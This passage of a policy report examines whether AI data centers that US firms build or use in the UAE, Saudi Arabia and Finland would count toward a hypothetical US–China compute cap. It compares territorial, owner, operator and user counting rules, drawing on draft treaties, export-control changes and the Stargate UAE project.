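# Would US firms' data centers in the Gulf and other countries count under a US–China compute cap?

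## What is a mutual compute cap, and is one on the table?

A mutual compute cap is an agreement that would hold the United States and China each to a fixed amount of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. No such agreement exists, and as of late November 2026 neither government appears to have proposed one. Researchers have drafted treaties that would limit AI computing in related ways, which give some idea of how a cap could be worded.

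US firms are building or planning large data centers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and elsewhere. This is offshore compute, meaning AI capacity located outside the country whose firms own, operate or use it. Under any cap on national totals, it could count toward the US total, the total of the host state (the country where the data center is located), or no capped total at all. A treaty would therefore need a counting rule, a provision specifying which country's total a given chip or data center counts toward.

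### What AI chips do, and why governments could limit them

An AI model is a very large set of numbers used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the outputs. Running the finished model on new inputs is called inference. Both training and inference consist mostly of multiplication and addition, and AI chips perform enormous numbers of these operations in parallel. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together, so companies put them in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling and fast cabling. People can use the chips from anywhere, which is called remote access. For example, a company in California can rent machines on another continent.

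Chips are easier for governments to control than other ingredients of AI, such as algorithms or the work of skilled researchers, because they are physical objects that few firms can make. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates about 90 percent of the advanced logic inside them, and ASML alone builds the lithography machines TSMC needs. It adds that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide because they use so much power. One Nvidia H100, the standard chip for comparisons, draws about 700 watts, and a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city.

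Because chips differ in speed, a treaty would need a common unit. The draft uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses any chip's capacity as a number of H100s. One H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. US export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers, so an H100 has a TPP of 15,824 (989 × 16).

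In open sources, it is much easier to learn who owns an AI chip than where it is. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch AI put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them, a little over three quarters, to the companies that own them, but its catalog of data centers covered only 15 percent of the total. Part of this gap exists because the catalog included only large, visible sites. Treaty inspectors would also have declarations and sales records to work from. Satellites reliably detect sites above roughly 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones.

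A long-standing objection to any limit on compute is that AI progress also depends on better algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate held, a cap left unchanged for three years would then allow training equivalent to 27 times the compute it allowed at signing. This is why their draft also restricts research into algorithms. A cap on compute alone would not, so the parties would have to keep revising it.

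### Three things a cap could limit

"Compute cap" can mean at least three different limits.

- A cap on installed stock limits the capacity a country has in place at a given moment. Example: neither country may have more than 10 million H100e installed on 31 December.
- A cap on use limits the number of operations over a period. Example: neither country may perform more than 10²⁹ operations on AI chips in a calendar year.
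- A cap on the single training run limits how much computation may go into one model. Example: nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.

The first two figures are invented for illustration, and the third comes from the draft treaty. The three limits can allow very different amounts of computing. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions for training (8-bit numbers, chips at half of full speed), one H100 performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year. A stock of 10 million could therefore perform about 3 × 10²⁹, three times what the example cap on use would allow. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would reach the single-run limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. A country could respect that limit and still own any number of chips.

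Location matters most for the cap on installed stock. The parties must decide whose total, if anyone's, each chip counts toward, and the most obvious way is to go by where the chip is. If a data center in the Gulf counts toward neither total, the party whose firms use it gains capacity without using any of its allowance.

Under a cap on annual use, a data center's location matters somewhat less, because remote access lets a customer in one country run computations in another. Negotiators could count those computations by where they run or by who ordered them, but either method would require good logs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a similar approach called "compute accounting". A data center keeps a record of what its chips have done, and verifiers check it, for instance by running some of the jobs again. The operator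 then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run to have taken place. The same record could in principle be used to calculate annual use. However, rerunning a job requires a computer that both sides trust with each other's secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

If a cap applies to each training run rather than to a country's total compute, location hardly affects whether a run is too large. A run of 10²⁵ operations is too large under the example rule whether it takes place in Texas, Guizhou or Abu Dhabi. Location does affect which government has to stop the run. If nearly every state has joined the treaty, the host state can stop it. If only the US and China have joined, a run in a third country is forbidden only if the treaty covers the company behind it.

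### The bargain: chips for limits

The United States has the larger industry and the better chips, so China would need a reason to accept a ceiling. The usual suggestion is relief from US export controls, the licensing rules that determine which chips American firms may sell to Chinese buyers. The United States would allow sales of better chips, and in return China would declare its data centers, open them to some form of inspection and keep its total compute under the agreed figure. The United States would also accept a ceiling and inspections.

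This is a reconstruction from what each side wants, and no such offer is on record. The closest published text is an article on chip sales in the draft by Scher and colleagues. It presumes approval for sales between members and denial for sales to non-members, so that access to chips becomes a reward for joining. The draft is stricter about chip-making machines, which can be exported, even between members, only with the consensus of an executive council that includes both the United States and China. The reasoning is that AI chips last only a few years, whereas a country that had built up a chip industry inside the treaty could leave and keep producing. The same worry would presumably make Washington far more willing to sell chips than chip-making equipment in a bilateral deal.

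It is unclear how much China would concede to get US chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese firms can buy under license, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, which he thought was many years behind. But Bessent has an interest in presenting the controls as harmless to American sellers, and weak demand for a second-tier chip is little evidence of weak demand for the best ones. Beijing can also bargain with minerals. Its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. If China can get chip controls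 eased in exchange for minerals, it has less reason to accept limits on its own computing.

A mutual compute cap would limit both countries, whereas US export controls limit only China. Washington writes those controls alone and can tighten them overnight, as it did on 16 November 2026 with a rule that also covers chips Chinese firms rent abroad. China does not have to agree to them or declare anything. Because the controls restrict only Chinese capacity, nobody has to calculate the American total, and it does not matter whether a US firm's own computing takes place in Virginia or in the Gulf. A mutual cap would require a definition of the American total, and China would have an interest in what that definition includes.

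Unlike export controls, such a cap would also require the United States to give up at least part of its lead in AI. Scher and colleagues list as a drawback of their own plan that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". A cap with a higher ceiling for the United States could preserve some of the lead, but it would be worth less to China.

### What the published drafts do about third countries

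The draft by Scher and colleagues is a full treaty text with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition, open to all states, to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at every cognitive task. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring of those above 10²². Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. The executive council may limit how many AI chips the world produces in a year, but the draft sets no national totals and does not divide the chips among countries.

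The draft has no counting rule and relies on the word "jurisdiction" instead. Members must prevent the development of superintelligence "within their borders and jurisdictions". No member may permit forbidden training by "any entity within its jurisdiction", and members must ensure that all large clusters "within their jurisdiction" are in declared facilities. The article on definitions explains twenty terms but not jurisdiction. States ordinarily claim authority over what happens on their soil and, within limits, over their own companies' conduct abroad. Under this wording, a data center in the Emirates run by an American company could fall within the jurisdiction of both the Emirates and the United States.

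This does little harm in the draft, because double coverage is welcome when the aim is to forbid something everywhere. The commentary on the research ban shows that the overlap is deliberate. It gives the example of a company in one country that hires an employee in a second, who remotely operates chips in a third, and each of the three states is meant to prevent its own part of the work. Double coverage would be a problem for a cap on totals, because counting the same data center's chips under two states would make the sum wrong.

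The draft also allows only members to "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so it matters who owns and runs the chips as well as where they are. Inspection depends on location, since the state where a suspected site stands must grant access within 24 hours. Non-members could still rent chips inside member states by remote access, under monitoring, though the commentary adds that the coalition could ban this too. Another suggestion is that countries worried about a partner's withdrawal could move key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it if the partner left. US firms have not gone to the Gulf for this reason, but the idea shows that chips abroad need not be a loophole and could even discourage a country from leaving.

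Other proposals give the matter less attention. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the policies in eight of them. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only the draft by Scher and colleagues would restrict cloud access for non-members, and none of the policies compared assigns chips to a country's total. The comparison covers technical enforcement and excludes legal and sovereignty problems, so the counting problem could be present in some of the eight proposals without appearing there. Scher and Thiergart observe that verification is easier when AI computing sits in few countries, because fewer governments have to cooperate. Building offshore makes verification harder, since inspectors may need the consent of each new host government.

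### Where the US–China talks stand

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had met three times in 2026 by late November: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

The Washington summit produced the year's first standing arrangement on AI. The two governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, to exchange views on risks and benefits. They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported from the White House fact sheet. Such a channel is for warning and explanation, and does not require either side to have fewer chips.

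Trump and Xi took different positions in public. Xi called for the countries to draw on their respective strengths rather than guard against each other, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Two days earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that after the summit he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China, because the United States led by at least a year. Since he gave that lead as his reason for not slowing down, he is unlikely to sponsor a cap that would narrow it.

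According to Bessent, the leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. He said in the same interview that American labs needed to keep their technological lead. According to the Chinese account, there would be more cooperation on AI, and RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026), a Polish report on it, lists keeping AI systems "under human control" among the subjects of the talks. Washington had tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures the same week. The leaders were next due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they were expected to discuss tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade,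 tech disputes linger* (2026).

A mutual compute cap is for now an idea in research papers. Nothing in the published accounts of the September and November meetings indicates that compute limits were discussed. Those accounts are short, and the White House had issued none of its own in the first hours after the Shenzhen meeting, so a private discussion is possible. But the agreements on record concern communication and human control, and chips come up in connection with trade restrictions.

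### An example from Abu Dhabi

OpenAI, an American company, uses chips in Abu Dhabi that an Emirati firm houses. Suppose the United States and China agree to cap their installed stocks of chips, and the Emirates don't sign the treaty. If the treaty counts chips by location, the ones in Abu Dhabi count toward neither country's total. If it counts them by the company that uses them, they count toward the US total, even though US inspectors have no automatic right to enter the building. The draft treaty's phrase "any entity within its jurisdiction" could support either reading.

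## What have US firms built or planned in the Gulf and other countries?

Stargate UAE, the site in Abu Dhabi, has probably not started operating yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, a directory entry updated on 18 November 2026, lists its computing capacity as zero. Epoch AI expects the first two buildings to open in December. Much more computing capacity is planned for the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but most of it is years away. In the Gulf, a cap signed this winter would therefore apply mainly to chips not yet installed.

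US firms already run some data centers in the Gulf. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had sites in the UAE and Bahrain when Iranian strikes damaged three of them in March 2026. But the largest new projects belong to local companies working with American partners. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the Abu Dhabi campus that includes Stargate UAE. Humain, a Saudi AI company, belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

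The table below runs from what is already operating to what is only a target. It draws on Epoch AI's estimates and on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), which announced the Abu Dhabi campus. The Amazon entry and the campus's current status come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The Saudi figures are from The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* and the Finnish ones from IBTimes UK's *Can Trump Actually Impose a 'Tremendous Tax' on US Tech Firms* (2026). A dash means none of these sources gives the detail.

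| Site | Megawatts | H100e | Land and buildings | Chip owner | Operator | Main users | Status and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS data centers, UAE and Bahrain | – | – | – | Presumably Amazon | Amazon | Cloud customers | In service before the war; three damaged in March 2026, service still disrupted in September |
| Google, Hamina, Finland | – | – | – | Presumably Google | Google | – | Running (November 2026) |
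| Stargate UAE, first two buildings | 200 | 253,000 | G42 builds; land title – | Likely G42 | G42 with US partners | OpenAI | Under construction; expected December 2026 |
| Stargate UAE, complete (includes the row above) | 1,000 | 2,021,000 | G42 builds; land title – | Likely G42 | G42 with US partners | OpenAI | Expected January 2028 |
| Rest of the Abu Dhabi campus | 4,000 | – | G42 builds; land title – | – | G42 with US partners | US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers | On paper; probably to be spread over several sites |
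| Humain project with Nvidia, Saudi Arabia | 84 | – | – | – | – | – | Announced October 2026 |
| Humain, all sites | More than 6,000 | – | – | – | – | – | Target for 2034 |

### The Abu Dhabi campus

Donald Trump and UAE President Mohamed bin Zayed attended the unveiling of the campus in May 2025. The unveiling came with a new framework between the two governments, the "US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership". According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, G42 would build 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centers on 10 square miles and operate them with several US companies. Only US hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centers) and approved cloud providers would have access to the computing power.

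Stargate UAE is the first phase of this campus, a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. An October opinion article in The National says that people often confuse the cluster with the campus, and that everything beyond the cluster is still only planned. The distinction matters for a cap because, of the campus's headline 5 GW, only 1 GW is under construction and about 0.2 GW may open this year.

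Even the estimate for this year is uncertain. Epoch AI combines satellite images, company statements and information on chip supply, but its latest image of the site, from 16 November 2025, shows two partly finished buildings and no clear sign of others. To guess when they would open, Epoch AI compared them with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which is more than a year late and now due in December. The Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman but were going up faster. The comparison is a reasonable way to forecast an opening date, but it cannot confirm that chips have arrived.

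Epoch AI's central estimate is that the full gigawatt will be finished in January 2028. In its optimistic case, work on the last eight buildings, of 100 megawatts (MW) each, starts all at once in December 2025 and takes a year and a half, so the cluster is finished by the third quarter of 2027, but builders usually stagger such work. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW to hold about 1,265 H100 equivalents per megawatt and the other 800 MW about 2,210, presumably because later chips do more computing with the same power. An estimate of the site's computing power based on megawatts alone would therefore be far off.

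G42 is fairly clearly Emirati. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it. The Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, the ruling family and the American private equity firm Silver Lake hold stakes, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025). The ownership of the chips is less clear. Epoch AI names G42 only as the likely owner and says reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy them.

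When the two governments announced the deal, nobody had said how the partners would divide the chips or what part G42 would play in managing those it did not own, according to Just Security's 2025 analysis *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. The analysis suggested that Washington might fear an arrangement in which G42 owned the whole cluster and US companies only rented their portions, because a single national project could then pool all the chips on the site. If Epoch AI is right about the likely owner, the first phase comes close to that arrangement.

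The main user is also less clear than the table suggests. OpenAI will run its models there, but Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the finished cluster could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. A ministry in Abu Dhabi might then use an American company's model running on Emirati chips.

### How many chips the UAE may import

In May 2025 the US and the UAE had a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, two anonymous sources told Reuters. The agreement would run through at least 2027 and possibly until 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of the chips each year, and the rest would go to US companies such as Microsoft and Oracle that might build data centers in the UAE. For every facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. Malay Mail adds that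 the terms were still under negotiation, that opposition was growing inside the US government, and that a working group would later define which chips counted as advanced. The 500,000 figure is therefore a reported draft term and does not show how many chips have arrived.

G42's share of the old allowance, 100,000 chips a year, can still help indicate who might own Stargate UAE. Just Security estimated that the full 5 GW could hold up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about 500,000 per gigawatt. G42 would therefore need five years to fill one gigawatt from its own share, but Epoch AI expects the cluster to be complete by early 2028. The schedule could still work if American partners own some of the chips, if newer, more power-hungry chips mean fewer are needed, or if the old allowance no longer applies.

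The last of these became more plausible in July 2026, when Washington loosened its controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the export-control office of the Commerce Department, moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that face extra restrictions and into a favored group called A:5. Advanced chips bound for the UAE still need a license unless they go to an approved organization. The approved list, as Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) sets it out, has three parts:

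- UAE government agencies, but not state-owned companies.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.
- The Emirati firms G42 and Core42, for 270 days.

The license exemption applies only if the buyer and every end user are on the approved list, according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder* (2026). G42 can import chips for OpenAI's use without a license because both companies are on the list. The exemption would not cover the same chips if G42 rented them to an unlisted Saudi or Indian company.

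Microsoft made an earlier deal with G42 under the Biden administration. According to Just Security, senior US officials publicly endorsed the deal, and the negotiations focused on security commitments. At the time, Microsoft needed separate licenses for the chips it sent to the UAE. Since July, it has been able to bring in chips for itself and other approved users without separate licenses.

Because the approved companies don't have to apply for a license, it is hard to see how Washington would hold them to a yearly number. However, Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) says that the approvals depend on the UAE's reaffirmed promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. The Gulf deals should therefore add capacity in the United States as well, some of it with Emirati money. An Emirati-owned data center in the United States would raise the reverse of the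 problem in Abu Dhabi, namely whether foreign-owned compute on American soil counts toward the US cap.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. According to Mondaq, each must either become a "U.S. company" or apply for approval to stay on the list. The Bureau would decide applications case by case on national security and foreign policy grounds. If G42 became a U.S. company, the chips in Abu Dhabi could become American-owned without moving. If it lost its approval, Oracle or OpenAI could still import chips in their own names, and ownership at the site might shift toward the American partners. Either outcome could occur within five months and would affect a cap that counted chips by owner.

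### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi plans are at an earlier stage. During the same Gulf tour in May 2025, Trump announced $600 billion of Saudi commitments, including deals to buy large quantities of chips from Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. According to Just Security, Saudi Arabia would get access to about 1 GW of AI computing power, with a first order of 18,000 Nvidia chips. That order is under 4 percent of what the UAE's draft agreement allowed in a single year.

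Humain is the main Saudi buyer. In October 2026 it expanded its partnership with Nvidia, with plans for an 84 MW project, The National reports. At the densities Epoch AI expects in Abu Dhabi, the site would hold between 105,000 and 185,000 H100e. That would be substantial by present standards, but 84 MW is only 1.4 percent of the 6 GW Humain hopes to have by 2034. Negotiators would be unwise to treat such targets as capacity, because they depend on money, electricity and chip supply eight years ahead.

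The July 2026 rule covers only the UAE, so it did not lift the license requirement for chips bound for Saudi Arabia. This gives Washington more direct control over growth in Saudi Arabia than in the UAE. The American role in Saudi projects may also be different. Nvidia is a partner and chip supplier in the 84 MW project, and selling chips does not make a company their owner, operator or user. If Humain owns the site and runs Saudi work on it, the project would hardly be an American data center, even though every chip came from an American firm.

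### Other countries

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) gives a much wider but older picture, covering 775 data center projects outside the United States. It examines how often a foreign government could claim legal authority over a data center because of the nationality of the company running it. The researchers searched 193 countries and found projects in 123, worth $360 billion in total. For each country, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether the country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies, then reviewed the underlying news articles, announcements and industry reports by hand. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024.

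US firms tend to run the more expensive sites. They operated 18 percent of the projects, but those projects made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share was 27 percent by number and 56 percent by value. Chinese companies operated 8 percent of all projects, which made up 5 percent of the total value, and they had almost none of the value in AI projects.

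Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 53 percent of the projects in their sample, which made up 36 percent of its value. The American share of the total value could therefore be anywhere from 48 percent, if none of those operators was American, to 84 percent, if all of them were. Among projects with a known operator, the American share of the value was about 75 percent.

These figures are only a rough guide to compute. Most projects did not publish chip numbers, so the researchers used investment as a proxy, and a dollar buys different amounts of computing in different countries. They included planned projects as well as existing ones, and counted a company as an operator if it either ran the data center or provided cloud services there. They searched for sovereign projects, so they may have missed ordinary commercial data centers, many of which belong to American hyperscalers.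 China publishes little about its computing infrastructure, so the Chinese share is probably too low.

The data also predate the Gulf deals. At the time, the researchers found both American and Chinese operators in only five countries: Saudi Arabia, Chile, Kenya, Namibia and Norway. Under a cap, most host states would therefore have dealt with companies from only one of the capped countries.

Google's expansion in Finland is closer to what people usually mean by an American data center abroad than the mixed arrangement in Abu Dhabi is, because Google clearly operates its existing data center in Hamina. In September 2026, Google announced that it would invest €13 billion across Finland over two years. IBTimes UK notes that the money will also go to clean energy projects and local partnerships, so only part of it can go to chips.

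Emirati companies also have projects abroad. In 2025, the Emirati technology investor MGX was planning a 1.4 GW data center in France with the French AI developer Mistral, according to Just Security. The data center would be larger than Stargate UAE, and neither company is American. In a much smaller project, the Abu Dhabi company Aleria plans to install 3,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips in Switzerland with the American data storage firm DDN, The National reports. Both projects could add to the computing power outside the United States and China without obviously belonging to either country's total.

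### Why US firms build abroad

Electricity is the most pressing reason. Projects totaling about 2,300 GW are waiting to connect to the US grid, according to the opinion article in The National, and a new AI campus can wait years. Many of those projects may never go ahead, so the figure overstates real demand, but the delay affects all of them. Grid equipment is also scarce. *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute (AGSI), a research institute in Washington, reports that imports met 71 percent of American demand for large power transformers in 2023. New White House restrictions on foreign grid components could lengthen the wait.

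Local opposition has also made it harder to build in the United States. AGSI cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed AI data centers in their area, and an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent within four months. By 20 November 2026, voters had favored limits on data centers in 53 of 54 local ballot measures, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Such measures are likely to be held where opposition is already strong, but the results are still a clear warning to companies looking for sites.

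In the UAE, state-backed companies plan the power plants, the transmission lines and much of the demand together, so they can build quickly, but the country has no large surplus of electricity. At full load, the first gigawatt of Stargate would consume almost 9 terawatt-hours a year, nearly three times what all the data centers in the UAE used in 2025. The full campus would raise national electricity consumption by a quarter. Emirati utilities are therefore building a $6.1 billion solar and battery project, meant to deliver 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas-fired plant for data centers.

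The National also mentions that, despite the UAE's cheap power, hyperscalers with clean-energy commitments face a drawback there because they cannot sign their own contracts with renewable power producers.

The Gulf also attracts US firms because its sovereign wealth funds can finance projects as large as Stargate UAE, which Epoch AI estimates will eventually cost $37.9 billion. An American company that rents computing power from G42 does not have to pay for the building and chips up front. This helps explain why the ownership of Gulf sites is so mixed, since a host that provides the capital may also want to own what it has paid for.

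Finally, some customers live far from the United States. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, so a data center there can serve those users with less delay than one in Virginia. Some countries also require companies to store data locally. Google and Amazon would therefore have reason to keep servers abroad even if power and permits were easy to get at home. Training a model does not require being near customers, so a company that moves a training cluster abroad is more likely to be looking for power, permits or capital.

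Just Security objects that these offshore projects may replace data centers that could have been built in the United States, because American companies that can build in the Gulf have less reason to press for better permitting and more power at home.

### The Iranian strikes and the dispersal plan

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, weakened the assumption that the Gulf was a safe place for expensive buildings. After US and Israeli airstrikes, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two AWS data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon was still reporting disruption in the region in September, according to The Straits Times.

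Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, but published accounts do not describe a strike on it. In April Iran's armed forces issued a video that named the project as a potential target and showed its supposed location on a map. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and has been attacked by Iran. In October Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, warned that data centers across the region could become targets if the conflict resumed.

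In response, Emirati officials were revising the plan for the campus, six people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Four of them expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single site. Officials were considering underground buildings and might put facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. Engineers were adding electronic jamming equipment and interceptors against drones and missiles to the design.

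G42 told Reuters that work was going ahead as planned and that it kept the project's details under continuous review. This could be consistent with the anonymous accounts, as two of the sources also expected the first phase to continue at its present site with extra protection and the dispersal to affect the later phases. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the plan would affect costs and dates.

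Dispersal would probably make the remaining 4 GW slower and more expensive to build, because every site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. According to the opinion article in The National, large training runs work best when the chips are close together, so splitting a cluster can reduce its performance. Ten sites of 400 MW could be less useful for training one very large model than a single campus with the same number of chips, though they would serve ordinary customers about as well. A cap on installed stock would count both the same way.

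### Trump's threat to tax overseas data centers

On 20 November 2026 Trump said that US technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centers in other countries. He gave no details and said that he had not yet told his officials, according to ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026). His stated reason was that "China will take all of them", as quoted in Mollman's *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (2026). He also said that his administration would block a proposed data center in Finland, but did not name its owner.

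It was unclear whether Trump meant a tax or a ban. At one point he said that companies could build abroad if they paid. But according to the White House summary quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026), he said that the government would not allow them to build abroad at all.

The threat had not become policy by late November. The National still called it a threat on 26 November, and coverage from the days in between mentions no order, bill or rule to carry it out.

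A tax would also face legal obstacles. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Trump named no law delegating that power to him. A tariff would be an awkward substitute, because tariffs generally apply to imported goods and a data center in Finland is not an import. IBTimes UK adds that the Supreme Court ruled in 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, that the president cannot use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and take control in January, so Trump would need Democratic votes to pass a new tax law.

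The export rule of 16 November, by contrast, is already in force. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to any data center, in any country, that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. It addresses the danger Trump mentioned, Chinese use of overseas data centers, but does not stop Google from building in Finland for its own customers.

The threat is also hard to reconcile with his administration's actions. Trump helped unveil the Abu Dhabi campus in 2025, and in July 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier for eight American companies to bring chips to the UAE. Still, MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) says the threat adds policy risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region.

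If the tax became law and was worded to cover companies that build data centers abroad, it would apply to Google in Finland but might not apply to OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, because G42 is constructing the buildings there and probably owns the chips. American companies would then have a reason to rent from foreign owners instead of building. More of the computing power they use abroad would belong to firms like G42 and Humain, even if the chips, the buildings and the work stayed the same.

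## Which country would an offshore data center count against?

Of the four main counting rules, only user counting would clearly put Stargate UAE in the US total. Each rule links a chip to a country in a different way:

- Under territorial counting, a chip counts toward the country where it stands.
- Under owner counting, it counts toward the country where the owner's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.
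- Under operator counting, it counts toward the home country of the company that runs the data center day to day.
- Under user counting, it counts toward the home country of the company whose work it runs.

The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. If an American company sets up an Emirati subsidiary to buy chips, the ultimate parent is still American.

Several governments can claim legal authority over the same data center. Richardson and colleagues list the state where it is located, the operator's home state and the home state of the users whose data it holds. To cap national totals, negotiators have to assign each chip to one country or split it among countries in shares that add up to one.

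### Territorial counting

Territorial counting needs the least information. Inspectors have to establish how many chips are in a building and which country it is in, but they can ignore contracts and customers. They could start from declarations, compare these with import records and satellite images, and then visit the site. Territorial counting also prevents double counting, because a chip is in only one country at a time.

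This rule also matches what governments can enforce. A state that accepts a cap must be able to switch off chips if it exceeds the limit. The US government can do this in Texas under its ordinary authority over its own territory, but in Abu Dhabi it would need the Emirati government's help or leverage over an American company at the site.

However, the rule would let an American company build all its new capacity in the Gulf without adding to the US total. Oddly, a data center that an Emirati company built in Texas to match its investment in Abu Dhabi would use up part of the US allowance even if it ran only Emirati work.

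### Owner counting

If Oracle buys chips in California and ships them to Abu Dhabi, they still count toward the US total under owner counting, because Oracle is an American company. The best reason to choose this rule is that a country cannot lower its total by moving hardware abroad.

To count chips by owner, officials would identify who owns the chips, which may not be the building's owner, and trace the chain of ownership up to the ultimate owner. They would need invoices, company registers and audited accounts. Much of this evidence already exists. Epoch AI could trace more than three quarters of the world's frontier AI chips to their owners from public sources. A treaty could also require sales records from chip makers.

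Counting chips by owner would leave a loophole, because a company can use chips it doesn't own. If G42 owns the chips at Stargate UAE, OpenAI can run its models there without adding to the US total. A treaty would also need a rule for companies with several shareholders. Their chips could count against the country of the largest shareholder, the country of the controlling shareholder, or every shareholder's country in proportion to its stake. G42's owners include an Emirati sovereign fund and an American private equity firm. Counting by control would make all of G42's chips Emirati, while proportional counting would put a small part of them in the US total.

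### Operator counting

The operator is usually the company that can assign chips to customers, record how the chips are used and shut them down. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes companies that rent out computing power as intermediaries between AI companies and regulators. A government could enforce a limit by giving orders to a few operators instead of thousands of customers. The United States and China already do something similar with data. Richardson and colleagues note that both have laws compelling their companies to hand over data on request, wherever it is stored.

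Richardson and colleagues estimate that Washington could claim authority over about 76 percent of the world's computing capacity if it counted both data centers in the United States and those that American companies operate abroad. They start from an estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States, then add the 48 percent of foreign capacity, measured by investment value, that American companies operate (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). Counting by operator alone would give a lower US total, because it would exclude foreign-run data centers in the United States.

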